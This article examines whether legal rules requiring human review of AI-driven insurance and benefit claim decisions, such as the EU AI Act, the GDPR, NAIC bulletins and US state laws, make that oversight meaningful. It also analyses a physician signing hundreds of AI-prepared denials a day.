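Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that human overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

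A public agency could comply with much of Article 14 by adding an override button and a training course on automation bias. The evidence that such training works is weak, and the article doesn't require the agency to measure how many errors its staff catch.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026, moves that date to 2 December 2027 for benefit decisions and similar uses.

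The Act also covers only some claims decisions. Its list of high-risk uses includes decisions by public authorities to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. For private insurers, it includes pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, but not claims handling. An insurer that uses AI to deny a pet insurance claim therefore has no duties under Article 14. An agency that copied Robodebt would probably have none either, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

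Connecticut may soon require private insurers to have mechanisms for halting unauthorised AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). The proposal dates from December 2026 and is not yet binding. A halt mechanism would help once someone had noticed that a payout agent was exceeding its authority, but it would do little about an agent that was authorised to deny claims and denied the wrong ones.

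### The right to contest

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data. Unlike the AI Act, Article 22 covers simple rule-following software.

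Germany has used the exception for decisions authorised by law to write a special rule for insurers. They may decide a claim entirely by software if they grant the customer's request. They generally may not refuse one this way, except for certain medical bills with binding fee rules, where the customer can ask for a human. This gives insurers a reason to automate approvals and have people handle denials, as many do anyway.

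A 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice makes it harder for an insurer to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision. A lender had refused a woman credit after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

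If an insurer bought predictions of recovery times from another company and almost always followed them, its customers could argue that the prediction counted as the decision. The judgment is a less direct guide when the insurer runs the software itself. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities fill some of that gap, stating that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Britain, which has its own version of the GDPR, has written a similar test of "meaningful human involvement" into statute.

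A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that human involvement is only token, since the AI may be accurate. A court would need other evidence, such as how long the reviewer had each file open or how many known errors the reviewer caught.

Claimants also need to know why they lost. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the software actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. Such an explanation could help a dog owner discover that the software had misread an invoice, but only if the owner asks for one.

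### Evidence that the system works

In December 2023 the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI, which many states have since issued in their own names. Under the bulletin, regulators expect insurers to keep a written programme for governing their AI systems and can request documents about it, including records of validation, testing and audits. The bulletin also covers model drift, the decline in a model's performance when new claims differ from those it learned from.

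The model bulletin explains how regulators will apply existing law. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Bulletin MC 25*, for example, relies partly on the state's Unfair Insurance Practices Act, which sets standards for investigating and settling claims. The law firm Day Pitney (2024) notes that Connecticut also requires insurers to certify their compliance every year, which the model bulletin does not.

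The NAIC developed the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, to give examiners better questions. Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, have been piloting it since March 2026. Some used it in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it to insurers as a separate questionnaire. According to NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), regulators planned to consider a final version at the November 2026 national meeting. It is unclear whether they adopted it there.

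Under the August 2026 draft, examiners can ask whether AI that affects consumers directly has a human in the loop, whether it handles a high volume of transactions, how the company finds and resolves errors, and whether the company cut staff when it introduced the system. For high-risk models, they can ask about tests for accuracy and drift, the date of the last test, and any regulatory action over the model. They can also ask how the company tracks complaints caused by AI. After feedback from the pilot, the NAIC added an explicit request for an inventory of models, according to its summary of changes to the *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*.

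The draft does not mention how often reviewers change the AI's decisions. States can add their own questions, so an examiner could still ask for this figure. The examiner would learn more by also asking how many decisions people checked, how the insurer chose them, and how many seeded errors the reviewers caught.

Two definitions in the draft could cause examiners to miss problems. Insurers set their own criteria for which models are high-risk, so an insurer that rated its claims software "moderate" might avoid the most detailed questions, unless the examiner challenged the rating. An "adverse consumer outcome" has to violate insurance standards, so an honest mistake that costs a claimant $500 may not count.

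The supplement is also optional for regulators and creates no new duties for insurers. At a meeting of the working group in August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a company that rates insurers' financial strength, said that insurers most consistently answer questions about AI governance by saying that a human is in the loop. He had seen little documentation to support this. He suggested asking whether reviewers have enough information, time and authority to question a result, and asking for an example of a person who changed one. An example would show that reviewers can overrule the software, but it would give almost no evidence of how often they catch errors, since even a careless team will have changed some result in a year.

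### A physician who signs 300 denials a day

Suppose a physician signs 300 AI-prepared denials a day, all based on medical necessity. In an eight-hour day without breaks, the physician has 96 seconds for each denial. Spending twenty minutes on each would take 100 hours.

The next table applies each rule as if it governed this physician's work.

| Rule | What the signature achieves | What the insurer may still breach |
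|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1120 | A licensed physician makes the denial | The duty to consider each patient's history and circumstances, and to use someone competent in the clinical issue |
| Arizona's law | A physician handles every denial | The duty to use independent judgment and not rely solely on the AI |
| Texas's law | Possibly nothing | The ban on denials made "partly" by an automated system |
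| Medicare Advantage rules | A physician reviews the denial before it goes out | The duty to base it on the patient's own records, and to use a reviewer with relevant expertise |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | A benefit agency can name someone able to override the AI (private claims are not covered) | The related duty to give that person adequate support |
| Article 22 of the GDPR | The insurer can argue that the decision is not solely automated | The limits on automated decisions, if the signature is only a token |
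| NAIC bulletin | The insurer can report a human in the loop | The expectation that it tests and documents the system |

None of these rules sets a minimum time per file, and some denials are simple, so a fast review doesn't by itself prove a breach. But a physician who reviews 300 files a day, at 96 seconds each, will struggle to convince a court that they read the long hospital records and weighed the treating doctors' opinions.

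The physician's reversals would add to the evidence. Suppose the physician reviews 1,500 proposed denials in a week and approves all of them. If 10% were wrong and the physician noticed a tenth of those, the physician would reverse about 15 on average, and the chance of reversing none would be less than one in a million. Either the AI makes far fewer mistakes than that, or the physician catches almost none of them. An independent review of a few hundred of the files would show which explanation is right.

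The insurer could reduce its legal risk without making better decisions. It could slow the physician to 100 denials a day, record that every file was open for five minutes, and require a sentence of reasons that the AI also drafts. These changes would make the paperwork look much better, but they would help patients only if the physician caught more errors.

### Does a duty to review protect anyone?

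Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring some form of human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies with such a requirement. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials must be free to overrule an algorithm, and others required officials' involvement to be meaningful.

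Green argues that the policies assume people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the research shows that they often can't. Requiring oversight therefore makes a faulty system look safe when it isn't. An agency that might have had to abandon an unreliable algorithm can keep it by adding a caseworker. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the caseworker. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

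The experiments on reviewers support Green's first step, although detection rates vary widely and a well-designed screen can raise them. His second step is harder to test, because nobody can observe what agencies would have done without oversight rules. Some might have dropped the algorithm, but others would have run it with no human involvement. Michigan's fraud findings were wrong less often when staff took some part, so they are not evidence that removing the staff would have protected claimants.

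Human reviewers can also be useful for reasons other than catching errors. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), list several, including taking responsibility, giving reasons and treating the person affected with dignity. A claimant can ask a named physician why the insurer refused an operation, and a court can question that physician under oath. The claimant may also be able to sue if the promised human review didn't happen, without first proving an error rate. The two surviving claims in the nH Predict lawsuit rest on a promise of human review.

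Holding a named person responsible works only if that person has real power. A physician who would be fired for reversing too many denials can take the blame but can't do much for patients. The managers who set the workload should also be held responsible, since they decided that each patient would get 96 seconds. A right to an explanation doesn't help the many claimants who never find out that a decision was wrong.

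Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show, under Green's proposal, that using one is appropriate and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. For claims, the agency could test the oversight by having its own staff, with their normal workload, review decisions that include known errors.

Lawmakers already set numerical standards like these elsewhere. Under EU rules, many airport security screeners must catch a minimum share of fake threats, and the US government sets the number, rather than the percentage, of unemployment claims that each state must audit. A fixed number would also suit insurers of different sizes. A minimum detection rate would be harder to write because insurers could meet it by planting obvious errors, so a regulator would have to supply the test cases or check their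 difficulty.
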